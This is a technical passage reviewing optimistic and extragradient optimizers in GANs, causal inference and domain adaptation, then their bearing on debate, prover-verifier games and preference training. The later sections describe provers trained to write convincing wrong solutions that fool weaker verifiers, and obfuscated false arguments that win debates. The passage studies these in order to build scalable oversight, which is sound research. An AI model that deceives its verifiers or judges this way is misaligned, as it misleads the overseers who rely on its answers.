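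A handful of generators is too small a sample to establish how rare optimistic optimizers are across the field, and the evidence is thinnest for few-step diffusion models. A diffusion model normally produces an image in many small steps, and developers often train a faster version that needs only a few. Lin and colleagues note that many of the best few-step models still use adversarial training as a final refinement, because other methods leave images slightly blurred. They don't list those models' optimizers, and they trained their own model from scratch, so its settings are only indirect evidence of what developers use for refinement.

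### Estimating causes with a critic

Suppose researchers want to know how much a heart drug helps patients who take it reliably. Those patients also tend to look after their health in other ways, so a network that predicts health from adherence will overestimate the drug's effect. Researchers can avoid this bias by using the price of the prescription as an instrumental variable. Price affects whether patients take the drug but has no direct effect on their health, so it can serve as a natural experiment.

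Bennett, Kallus and Schnabel (2019), in *Deep Generalized Method of Moments for Instrumental Variable Analysis*, turned this idea into a game called DeepGMM. A predictor g estimates the outcome Y from the treatment X. If g is correct, its errors average to zero however one weights them by a function of the instrument Z. A critic f searches for a weighting that exposes an error. The predictor minimizes and the critic maximizes the average of

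f(Z)·(Y − g(X)) − ¼·f(Z)²·(Y − g̃(X))²

where g̃ is a recent copy of g that the program treats as fixed. With one weight per player, and after recentering and rescaling, this is the θφ game with a penalty on φ. When g is correct, the critic's best choice is f = 0, so with enough data the penalty damps the rotation without moving the solution. Bennett and colleagues found this term crucial for solving the game.

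The DeepGMM researchers trained both networks with Optimistic Adam, which they found "more stable than standard alternating descent steps using SGD or Adam". They gave this as their reason for adopting it but published no numbers for the comparison. Their tables instead compare ways of estimating the effect. In four tests with 2,000 training points, a critic of 20 hidden units and ten runs each, DeepGMM had the lowest mean squared error on three curves and narrowly lost on a straight line. On the sine curve, its error was 0.02 and the best rival's was 0.04.

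They then replaced the instrument, the treatment or both with images of handwritten digits and used 20,000 training points. In *Minimax Estimation of Conditional Moment Models*, Dikkala, Lewis and colleagues (2020) later reran the DeepGMM code on tasks of the same design and compared it with their own network estimator, which uses a simpler penalty on the critic.

| Mean squared error | DeepGMM, Bennett and colleagues | Best rival in the same test | DeepGMM, rerun by Dikkala and colleagues | Dikkala and colleagues' network |
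|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image as instrument | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Image as treatment | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Both | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DeepGMM's errors were roughly twice as large in the rerun. The two teams' data may have differed slightly, but a gap this large suggests the result depends heavily on training details, even with an optimizer chosen for stability. Dikkala and colleagues also found that methods without neural networks often did better. With ten treatments and ten instruments, a version based on random forests beat most of the others.

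Optimistic Adam had a direct route into this field because Vasilis Syrgkanis, one of Dikkala's coauthors, had helped devise it. Dikkala and colleagues cite the method and describe their own network training as heuristic first-order dynamics, which is not enough evidence to count them as adopters. The evidence for later adoption is clearer. *The Variational Method of Moments* (2020) uses Optimistic Adam in its experiments because earlier work had used it, and leaves newer and possibly more efficient game optimizers to future research. *Causal Inference Under Unmeasured Confounding With Negative Controls* (2021) recommends it as an improvement on simultaneous Adam when both players are neural networks.

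This setting suits the method much better than image generation does. The networks are small, so the extra memory hardly matters. Both players share one payoff, so the game is close to the zero-sum games studied in the theory. Most importantly, the solution itself matters, because Bennett and colleagues proved that approximate equilibria converge to the true causal relationship as the data grow, under conditions that include limits on the complexity of the networks. A GAN can produce good pictures even if it stops at a saddle point of the generator's loss, but an economist can't check an estimate by eye because the true effect is unknown.

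None of this work measures how much optimism contributes. The penalty on the critic also damps rotation under any optimizer. The critic's learning rate also differs from the predictor's, and was five times as large in most of Bennett and colleagues' tests.

### Domain-adversarial training

Extragradient did worse in another adversarial problem, domain-adversarial training. This method is meant for classifiers that are trained on labeled images of one kind, such as computer renderings, and often fail on another kind, such as photographs. It uses three networks. A feature extractor processes images of both kinds, a classifier is trained to predict the labels from the extracted features, and a domain classifier is trained to identify which kind of image the features came from. The feature extractor is trained to help the classifier and hinder the domain classifier, so the game is partly cooperative.

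Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, compared optimizers on this game. Their proposal was to treat training as a path through weight space and to follow it more accurately with Runge–Kutta methods, which are standard tools for solving differential equations. The second-order version, RK2, computes the same two gradients as extragradient but averages them:

ω ← ω − (η/2)·(F(ω) + F(ω − ηF(ω)))

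The fourth-order version, RK4, combines four gradients. The first test transferred a digit classifier between two handwriting datasets, from MNIST to USPS. The search covered the same eight learning rates, two schedules and three strengths of the adversarial term for every optimizer, plus an additional setting for consensus optimization.

| Optimizer | Best accuracy on the new dataset |
|---|---|
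| Extragradient | 86.7% |
| Gradient descent | 90.0% |
| Gradient descent with Nesterov momentum | 93.2% |
| Consensus optimization | 93.8% |
| RK2 | 95.3% |
| RK4 | 95.9% |

These are the best results from a search with a single seed, so small differences mean little. Extragradient came last because it diverged at learning rates above 0.006. Acuna and colleagues did not test ExtraAdam or Optimistic Adam, and they found Adam to be the least stable of the usual optimizers for this task.

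They argue that extragradient needs a small learning rate in this game, but their derivation limits the rate only in directions where ordinary curvature is stronger than rotation. Comparing their three-player example, which is dominated by rotation, with an ordinary minimization shows the difference.

| Largest stable learning rate | Acuna and colleagues' rotating example | Minimizing θ²/2 |
|---|---|---|
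| Gradient descent | 0.0006 | 2 |
| Extragradient | 0.011 | 1 |
| RK2 | 0.0067 | 2 |

(The published limit for gradient descent is 0.0062, ten times what the published formula gives.) Extragradient allows the largest steps when rotation dominates, but only half the step size of the other two methods in ordinary minimization. On the θφ game at η = 0.1, RK2 multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1.000025 per step, so the weights follow an almost perfect circle. RK2 removes almost all of gradient descent's outward drift, but it needs damping from the game itself to reach the equilibrium.

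Extragradient's poor result therefore suggests that ordinary curvature mattered more than rotation in this game. Momentum's effect also suggests this, because momentum makes rotation worse but still improved gradient descent by three percentage points. Acuna and colleagues inferred that the rotation was strong from eigenvalues other researchers had found in GANs, and did not measure it themselves. But curvature explains only a factor of two in the learning rate, and their stability test ran gradient descent at 0.3. Why extragradient failed at such low rates remains unclear, particularly as RK2 worked with the same two gradients.

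RK2 also improved results on larger problems. On VisDA, a test of adapting models from renderings to photographs, it raised a 50-layer ResNet's accuracy to 73.8%, from 71.7% with tuned Nesterov momentum. With a stronger adversarial method, RK2 reached 76.4% after 10,500 iterations, compared with 72.9% after 29,500 without it. Each RK2 iteration took 1.9 times as long in a timing test, so the better result would still take only about two thirds of the time.

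Acuna and colleagues also varied the batch size on VisDA, which shows how minibatch noise affects a method that computes two gradients per step. RK2's lead over plain gradient descent grew from 5.4 points with batches of 64 to 6.8 with batches of 160. If the same held for extragradient in GANs, reducing the noise would increase its advantage.

### Computation, memory and code

The second gradient call is the most obvious reason not to use ExtraAdam. Lin and colleagues' largest one-step model already needs 1.88 times the training compute of AlphaFlow, a competing method without a discriminator. A second gradient call at every update would bring that close to 3.8 times. But compute is a weak explanation for why optimistic and extragradient optimizers were mostly not adopted. Many WGAN users accepted five discriminator updates per generator update. Optimistic Adam makes no extra gradient calls,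 and Lin and colleagues did not give compute as their reason for rejecting it.

Memory matters more as networks grow. For each weight, Adam stores the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages. Optimistic Adam and ExtraAdam each store one more value, which increases this part of the memory by 25%. Total memory grows by a smaller percentage, because training also stores the networks' intermediate results. Lin and colleagues' generator and discriminator have about 1.34 billion weights between them, so the extra value would take about 5.4 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. They list the discriminator's memory use as a limitation of adversarial training, but it is an inference that memory kept developers from trying these optimizers.

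ExtraAdam also complicates the code, because the program has to recompute the losses during each update, after both networks have taken their trial steps. Acuna and colleagues' published code for RK2, which has the same structure, fits on about a page, so this is only an inconvenience.

Optimistic Adam requires even less work, because Optax includes it. The documentation recommends it for the cycling that occurs in GAN training. Missing code is therefore at most a partial explanation, although the default settings may have led some users to conclude that optimism does not work. The defaults set β1 to 0.9 and give the ordinary step and the optimistic correction equal weight. On the θφ game with Adam's denominators fixed, these settings spiral outward faster than plain gradient descent. At that β1, the correction needs about nine times the weight of the step to reverse the spiral. The example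 in the documentation converges, but it gives the correction 100 times the weight.

### Recipes built around Adam

The best-documented obstacle is that GAN settings often work only with the optimizer they were tuned for. *Complex Momentum for Optimization in Games* describes an attempt to train BigGAN on CIFAR-10 with other optimizers. The researchers were "unable to succeed" with anything except the setups supplied with the code, and blamed brittle optimization. They then kept the supplied Adam code and changed little more than β1, which they allowed to be a complex number. This raised the best Inception Score to 9.25, 0.15 above the original code's. Each run took ten hours, and one search over β1 took about 1,000 GPU hours. A team that also had to search over learning rates and penalties for a new optimizer would need far more GPU time.

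The published recipe for the self-attention GAN gives the discriminator four times the generator's learning rate. Liu and colleagues instead gave the generator 25 times the discriminator's rate in their ImageNet experiment, for both Optimistic AdaGrad and simultaneous Adam. A developer who replaced the optimizer but kept the published rates would have tested a very different configuration from theirs.

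This obstacle affects every new optimizer. It explains why a modest improvement might not be enough for one to spread, but not why optimistic ones in particular failed to. A developer can also change Adam's β1 without installing anything, and Feng and colleagues found that Adam with a negative β1 did at least as well as the optimistic method. The same inertia helped Optimistic Adam in econometrics, where later researchers adopted it from DeepGMM without testing alternatives.

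### Larger gains from other changes

Developers with limited time had more promising things to try than a new optimizer. For R3GAN, modernizing the networks improved FID far more than the new loss did, with Adam used throughout. Lin and colleagues reported larger gains. Without the loss that ties outputs to their noise, their smallest model diverged at every penalty strength they tried, with an FID above 170 after 20 epochs; adding that loss brought FID down to about 54 at the best setting. Gradually reducing the loss's weight, instead of keeping it constant, improved FID after 100 epochs from 29.4 to 8.5. Passing the data through the generator's layers four times lowered the best FID in the one-step setting from 2.38 to 1.94.

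The optimizer papers typically report gains of two or three FID points on much smaller images. The scales are not comparable, but Lin and colleagues' figures include a change from failure to success, which no optimizer paper has demonstrated for a generator of this size. The availability of larger gains is documented and plausibly explains why developers ignored optimizers, but that explanation is an inference.

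Lin and colleagues also propose a cause of instability that optimism would not address. Many different mappings from noise to images produce the same overall distribution, and the adversarial loss does not favor any of them, so the generator can drift among equally good solutions throughout training. The optimistic correction depends on changes in the gradient. Both players' gradients stay near zero along a direction where every solution is equally good, so the correction is also near zero.

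Advocates also lacked a convincing large-scale demonstration. Liu and colleagues' ImageNet test came closest, but its baseline was weak. The lack of large tests may be as much a result of low adoption as a cause of it, since few groups would spend thousands of GPU hours on an optimizer that nobody else used. Lin and colleagues did try one of these optimizers on a large model, but their one-word verdict was unlikely to encourage others.

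### The move to diffusion models

Lin and colleagues write that GANs have "fallen out of favor because of their training instability and limited scalability". Diffusion and flow-matching models train a single network towards a fixed target, which avoids the cycling that can occur between two competing networks. As image generation moved to these models, fewer developers needed a game optimizer.

The shift to diffusion models can explain why optimistic and extragradient methods did not catch on later, but it came too late to explain their limited adoption at first. Daskalakis and colleagues proposed Optimistic Adam in 2017, and ExtraAdam followed in 2018. Dhariwal and Nichol's *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* did not appear until 2021. GAN research was at its height in between, and the developers of BigGAN and StyleGAN2 still chose Adam.

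The limited adoption is also hard for the optimizers' advocates to explain. Instability was one of the main complaints about GANs, and these methods were designed to damp it, so a reliable cure would have been in great demand. Either few developers gave the optimizers a fair trial, or those who did found that rotation was not their main problem. The experience with BigGAN supports the first explanation, and Lin and colleagues' appendix supports the second.

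## What carries over to training debaters, provers and verifiers

Someone who only wants good pictures can use a GAN's generator even if a different discriminator could tell its pictures from real ones. Convergence matters more to researchers who train language models against each other for safety, because they want to rely on how the models behave against an opponent.

### Why the safety arguments concern equilibrium

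In debate, two copies of a model defend different answers to a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise models on questions the judge cannot answer alone. A false answer should have a flaw somewhere, and the judge can check that flaw more easily once the opposing debater points it out. In an idealized version, a judge with modest computing power could correctly settle a very large class of problems, but the proof assumes that both debaters play optimally.

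Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, studied a related game with a single advocate. A powerful prover sends a message arguing for "yes", whether or not that is correct, and a weaker verifier tries to give the right answer. They wanted the verifier to have two properties:

- **Completeness:** whenever the answer is "yes", some prover can convince the verifier of it.
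- **Soundness:** when the answer is "no", no prover can convince the verifier otherwise.

Soundness must hold for every possible prover, including those the verifier was not trained against. A verifier that rejects every false proof from its training partner may still accept one from a prover that trains for another thousand steps. Debate has the same weakness. When the debaters are not at equilibrium, at least one could win more often by changing only its own arguments, and it might do so with a false argument that its opponent has not learned to rebut. Anil and colleagues warned that deploying such systems before they reach equilibrium could cause unexpected behavior.

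The kind of equilibrium also matters. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, varying which player commits to a strategy first and when the players see the problem. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information. If the verifier commits first, without having seen the problem, the Stackelberg equilibria, in which the leader anticipates the follower's best response, are exactly the complete and sound protocols. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) proves a similar result for conversations of many rounds, provided the losses measure performance on the worst possible input.

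If both players commit to their strategies simultaneously, every complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but so are some useless ones. For example, the verifier may ignore the prover, which then has no reason to send anything helpful. An optimistic or extragradient method could converge to that equilibrium as readily as to a good one.

Debate can also have bad equilibria, because the judge makes mistakes. The main worry is obfuscated arguments, in which the debater with the wrong answer builds a long, complicated case that the honest debater cannot refute concisely. If such cases persuade the judge, the best strategy for winning includes false arguments, and a better optimizer would only find that strategy sooner.

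### How researchers have trained these systems

Anil and colleagues came closest to GAN training. They used Adam with alternating updates because earlier work had found this as good as more sophisticated algorithms for adversarial games. They suspected that optimizers developed for GANs could help, but left that to future work. In the first of two tasks, the prover saw one bit and sent one of 16 symbols. For this task, Anil and colleagues used PyTorch's default Adam settings, including β1 = 0.9, and updated the verifier five times per prover update. In the second, the prover told the verifier where to look for a colored plus sign in a small image, and one verifier update per prover update worked just as well.

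They tested each verifier by freezing it and then either training the prover further or optimizing the messages directly. On the image task, precision (the share of "yes" verdicts that were correct) stayed at 1.0 against the stronger prover and 0.99 against the optimized messages. Verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover scored zero on both. But the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and the published figures come from the best checkpoint of the best of four runs. The fluctuation may have been rotation, especially given the high β1, but nobody measured it.

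In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained language models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems. In each round, they first trained a small verifier to score solutions, then trained a prover against it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that restrains how far each update moves the model. They instructed the prover to write either convincing correct solutions or convincing wrong ones. They reset both models to their initial weights every round and trained the verifier on a mix of solutions from all earlier provers.

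The verifiers became harder to fool. Those with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted every new attack after the first round, for up to 8,000 training steps. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until four rounds after the initial one. Training became unstable with even smaller verifiers. Under a different reward, the prover needed fewer steps to fool the verifier from round 1 to round 3, and more again from round 5. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that this pattern, though it looks like cycling, arose because honest and deceptive solutions had developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the math.

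Hammond and Adam-Day used PPO for both players on a task about matching graphs. To check programs, they fine-tuned GPT-4o provers and GPT-4o-mini verifiers over eight rounds of expert iteration, in which the models learn from their own successful conversations. They reported "mode collapse" both in debate and with a verifier working alone. The verifier started out accepting too few programs, and because the training data kept only its correct verdicts, it came to accept even fewer. Replacing some of its verdicts with the true answer greatly reduced the collapse. Rotation did not cause the collapse, so an optimistic update would probably not have fixed it.

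Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate questions about short stories. The judge could see only the parts of each story that the debaters quoted. They used a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the more persuasive of two speeches. They ran two rounds of training, starting each from the same supervised model, and kept the judge fixed. The final model beat its supervised starting point in 82.5% of debates, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. They reported no cycling, but there was little time for it to develop in two rounds.

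None of these four projects reported using an optimistic or extragradient method. Hammond and Adam-Day described algorithms that anticipate an opponent's learning, and listed not using them in the graph experiments as a limitation.

### Where the comparison with GANs breaks down

A GAN's generator learns from the discriminator's gradient with respect to each pixel. A language model samples its output one token at a time, and the gradient can't pass back through those samples. Reinforcement learning instead samples whole responses and makes those with high rewards more likely. This gives a much noisier estimate of the gradient, and noise can keep extragradient from converging even on problems where it converges with exact gradients. Extragradient also needs a second gradient at each step, which requires generating and judging a new set of debates.

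The optimistic correction is sensitive to noise because it depends on a small difference between two noisy gradients. If the noise in one batch is as large as the gradient itself, and the gradient changes by 5% per step as the opponent learns, the difference between successive gradients contains about 28 times as much noise as signal. Batches would have to be 800 times as large for the signal to equal the noise. Much of the noise cancels over many steps, since each gradient enters first with weight 2 and then with weight −1, but the variance of a single step is five times that of an ordinary gradient step.

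Daskalakis and colleagues argued that optimism needs a predictable next gradient, and their optimistic SGD did better with one discriminator update per generator update than with five. A simple calculation shows how much movement by the opponent the method can tolerate. Suppose the opponent circles steadily, so that a player's gradient g rises and falls like a sine wave. The optimistic forecast of the next gradient is 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁, and the simplest alternative is to assume it will equal gₜ. If the opponent turns through an angle α between the player's updates, the largest errors, relative to the height of the wave, are

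4·sin²(α/2) for the optimistic forecast and 2·sin(α/2) for the simple one.

The optimistic forecast is better only when α is below 60 degrees. In the θφ game at η = 0.1, each step turns the pair by less than 6 degrees, and optimism cuts the forecast error by about 90%. But if the opponent moves through 90 degrees between updates, optimism increases it by about 40%.

Long rounds are an extreme case. Kirchner and colleagues kept the verifier fixed while training the prover, so there was no opponent's update to predict. Both models restarted when the next round began, and the last gradient from the old round had been computed against a verifier no longer in use. An optimistic optimizer inside each round therefore could not correct cycling between rounds. Training the verifier on a mixture of past provers, as they did, is better suited to correcting this cycling because it makes old tricks less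 likely to work again.

Debaters may also affect each other less than a generator and discriminator do. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that rebuttals influenced the judge. It was just as accurate after one round of speeches, which allowed no rebuttals, as after two. Suppose the judge compares the strength of the two cases, f(a) − f(b), where each debater controls one term. Neither debater's best speech then depends on the other's, so nothing in this setup makes training rotate. Rotation becomes possible once rebuttals matter and no style of argument beats all the others. The theory of debate depends on rebuttals, so rotation could become a problem as judges and debaters improve.

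### Optimistic and extragradient training on human preferences

The closest direct tests come from training language models on preferences. A majority of people may prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. Most methods can't represent such a cycle because they assume that each response has a single quality score. With these preferences, a model that learns to beat its current self can go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Researchers therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a model that wins at least half the time against any other.

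*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) applied extragradient to this game. EGPO computes how often each response would beat those of the current model, then takes a trial step towards the responses that win more often. It recomputes the win rates against the trial model and uses them to update the model as it was before the trial step. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, with strength β, pulls the model towards a fixed reference model.

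The penalty damps rotation much as a gradient penalty does in a GAN. Suppose there are three responses, where A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. The reference model chooses them equally often, and the learning rate is 0.1. Mirror descent is the same method without the trial step. Close to the equilibrium, exact updates change the squared distance to it as follows.

| Penalty β | Mirror descent, after 1,000 gradient calls | Extragradient, after 1,000 gradient calls |
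|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 times the start | 0.66 |
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.000000004 | 0.00003 |

Without the penalty, only extragradient converges. At β = 0.01 it has a small lead, and at 0.1 the second gradient call adds little. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar pattern in simulations that used the same learning rate for each method. EGPO's advantage was largest at β = 0.01, and mirror descent performed about as well at larger values. As in a GAN, a strong penalty can also shift the solution, in this case towards the reference model.

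They then trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on safety-related prompts, with preferences from a second Gemma model. They ran each method for ten epochs and kept the two checkpoints that did best against the reference model. The other two baselines, Nash-MD and magnetic preference optimization (MPO), also aim for an equilibrium.

| Method | Win rate against the reference model | EGPO's win rate against it |
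|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent | 71.8–72.8% | 56.4–57.9% |
| Nash-MD | 72.8–72.9% | 53.3–56.0% |
| MPO | 70.2–71.9% | 50.6–53.1% |
| EGPO | 76.9–77.4% | – |

The comparison with mirror descent is the most informative because it comes closest to isolating the effect of the trial step. But it gave the methods equal epochs rather than equal computation, and each EGPO update takes two training iterations. EGPO's lead over MPO is small, and the published table has no error bars.

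The head-to-head results also give a lower bound on exploitability. In this symmetric game, the duality gap is twice the best opponent's win rate, minus one. EGPO beat one of the mirror descent checkpoints 57.9% of the time, so that checkpoint's gap is at least 0.158. No baseline beat either EGPO checkpoint more than 49.4% of the time. This is encouraging, but nobody trained an opponent to beat EGPO, so its true gap could be much larger than these results suggest.

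Zhou and colleagues proved that the final EGPO model converges at a geometric rate, with noise adding only a constant error. The proof assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, and it requires a learning rate below about 1 divided by twice the number of possible responses. For a million possible responses, that limit is 0.0000005, and a language model has far more possible responses than that. The bound on the error from noise also grows as β shrinks, so it is weakest at small β, where extragradient can help most.

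Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, tested the optimistic version, which they call ONPO. After each round, ONPO updates a stored model using the latest win rates. It then applies those win rates a second time, as a forecast of the next round's, to produce the model that generates the next responses. This is extrapolation from the past, applied to whole rounds of training. The forecast has a reasonable chance of being right because each update penalizes large changes to the model.

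ONPO was compared with INPO, an earlier method based on ordinary mirror descent. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a GPT-4 judge prefers the model's answers to a baseline's, and MT-Bench gives a score out of ten.

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | INPO | 35.3 | 25.3 | 7.46 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | ONPO | 42.8 | 29.7 | 7.68 |
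| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | INPO | 44.2 | 37.0 | 8.28 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | ONPO | 48.6 | 36.4 | 8.40 |

ONPO won five of the six comparisons, some by wide margins, and it kept its lead with Mistral on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard across a threefold range of learning rates. Optimism may not account for the whole lead, because INPO penalizes distance from a reference model and ONPO does not, which left ONPO freer to move towards responses the judge preferred. ONPO also trains on each round's data twice. The benchmarks compare answers with fixed baselines, so they do not measure how well an opponent could exploit either model.

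The theory does little to explain the scores. Zhang and colleagues proved that after T rounds, the duality gap of the average model is at most 4√D/T for the optimistic method, compared with 4√D/√T for mirror descent, where D is the largest possible KL divergence from the starting model. The gap cannot exceed 1, so the optimistic bound is informative only when T is greater than 4√D. D is at least the logarithm of the number of possible responses. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound is therefore informative only after more than 130 rounds. It also applies to the average of all the models, whereas the experiments used the last one.

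### Evidence from other games

Reinforcement learning researchers have tested some of the same methods on agents that play games. *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds extragradient steps and Lookahead to existing training algorithms. The modified algorithms came closer to equilibrium than the originals in rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, and improved teamwork in a simulated chase between predators and prey. Like the θφ game, rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies have no damping, which favors the modified algorithms.

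*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) supports a more conservative approach. It compares regularized policy gradient methods, including PPO, with algorithms designed for games with hidden information, and directly measures exploitability, the most important metric for debaters. The specialized algorithms did not outperform the simpler methods. Most of the specialized algorithms train against collections or averages of past opponents, so the comparison does not test optimism or extragradient. It still suggests that new training methods should be compared with simpler baselines.

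### Two ways to read the evidence

One reading is that researchers should regularize and tune ordinary methods first. Language model training usually penalizes moving away from a reference model, which damps rotation without extra gradient calls. The clearest collapse in the prover-verifier experiments came from how the researchers selected training data. Judges also gave little weight to rebuttals, so there may be little rotation in debate training. On this view, a new optimizer would at best speed up training that already converges.

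Alternatively, rotation may matter more here than it did for images. A penalty strong enough to damp it may also stop a debater from learning rebuttals that the reference model would never produce. With a weaker penalty, a debater could keep forgetting how to answer old false arguments as it learns to answer new ones. Its average score might hardly change, because its training partner has also stopped using the old arguments. EGPO's advantage at low β in simulations supports this concern.

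The first reading is the better guide to what to try first, since the remedies add little overhead and are already in use. The GAN results don't rule out the second reading, because image scores would not have revealed the failure it predicts.

### An experiment to separate them

A direct test could use grade-school math problems, where the true answers are known. Two small language models would defend different solutions, and the judge would use a program to check any single step that a debater challenged. The judge would then recognize every flaw a debater pointed out, so a false solution would win only if the opponent failed to find the flaw. Repeating the test with an ordinary model as judge would show how much more often false solutions win because of judge error.

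The baseline should be PPO with a tuned KL penalty, a tuned β1 and a mixture of past opponents. Researchers would compare it with the same setup plus an optimistic update, an extragradient step or Lookahead, giving each method the same number of tuning trials and the same total computation, including the computation used to generate debates. They would run all four methods at three penalty strengths: almost zero, the best value for the baseline, and ten times that value. They would also use two schedules, one in which the debaters update in turn and one in which each trains for 1,000 steps against a fixed opponent.

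The main score would be exploitability at the end of training. The researchers would freeze each final debater's weights and train several new opponents to defeat it with false solutions, starting some from old checkpoints. They would record how often the strongest opponent won. A tournament between checkpoints would reveal cycling directly, because a debater that beats its recent predecessors but loses to much older ones has probably been cycling.

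If scores vary between runs by about 4 percentage points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes about ten runs per setting. Testing every combination of four methods, three penalties and two schedules would then take 240 runs for each judge, which is feasible only with small models.

If the first reading is right, the new methods will reduce exploitability only when the penalty is close to zero, and the baseline will match them at its best setting. If the second is right, the new methods will still be harder to exploit than the baseline at its best setting, though the judge's average accuracy may not differ. The schedules provide a further check. An optimistic update inside each round should help when the debaters update in turn and do little when each trains for 1,000 steps against a fixed opponent. If it helps equally under both schedules, the benefit probably comes from something other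 than anticipating the opponent.
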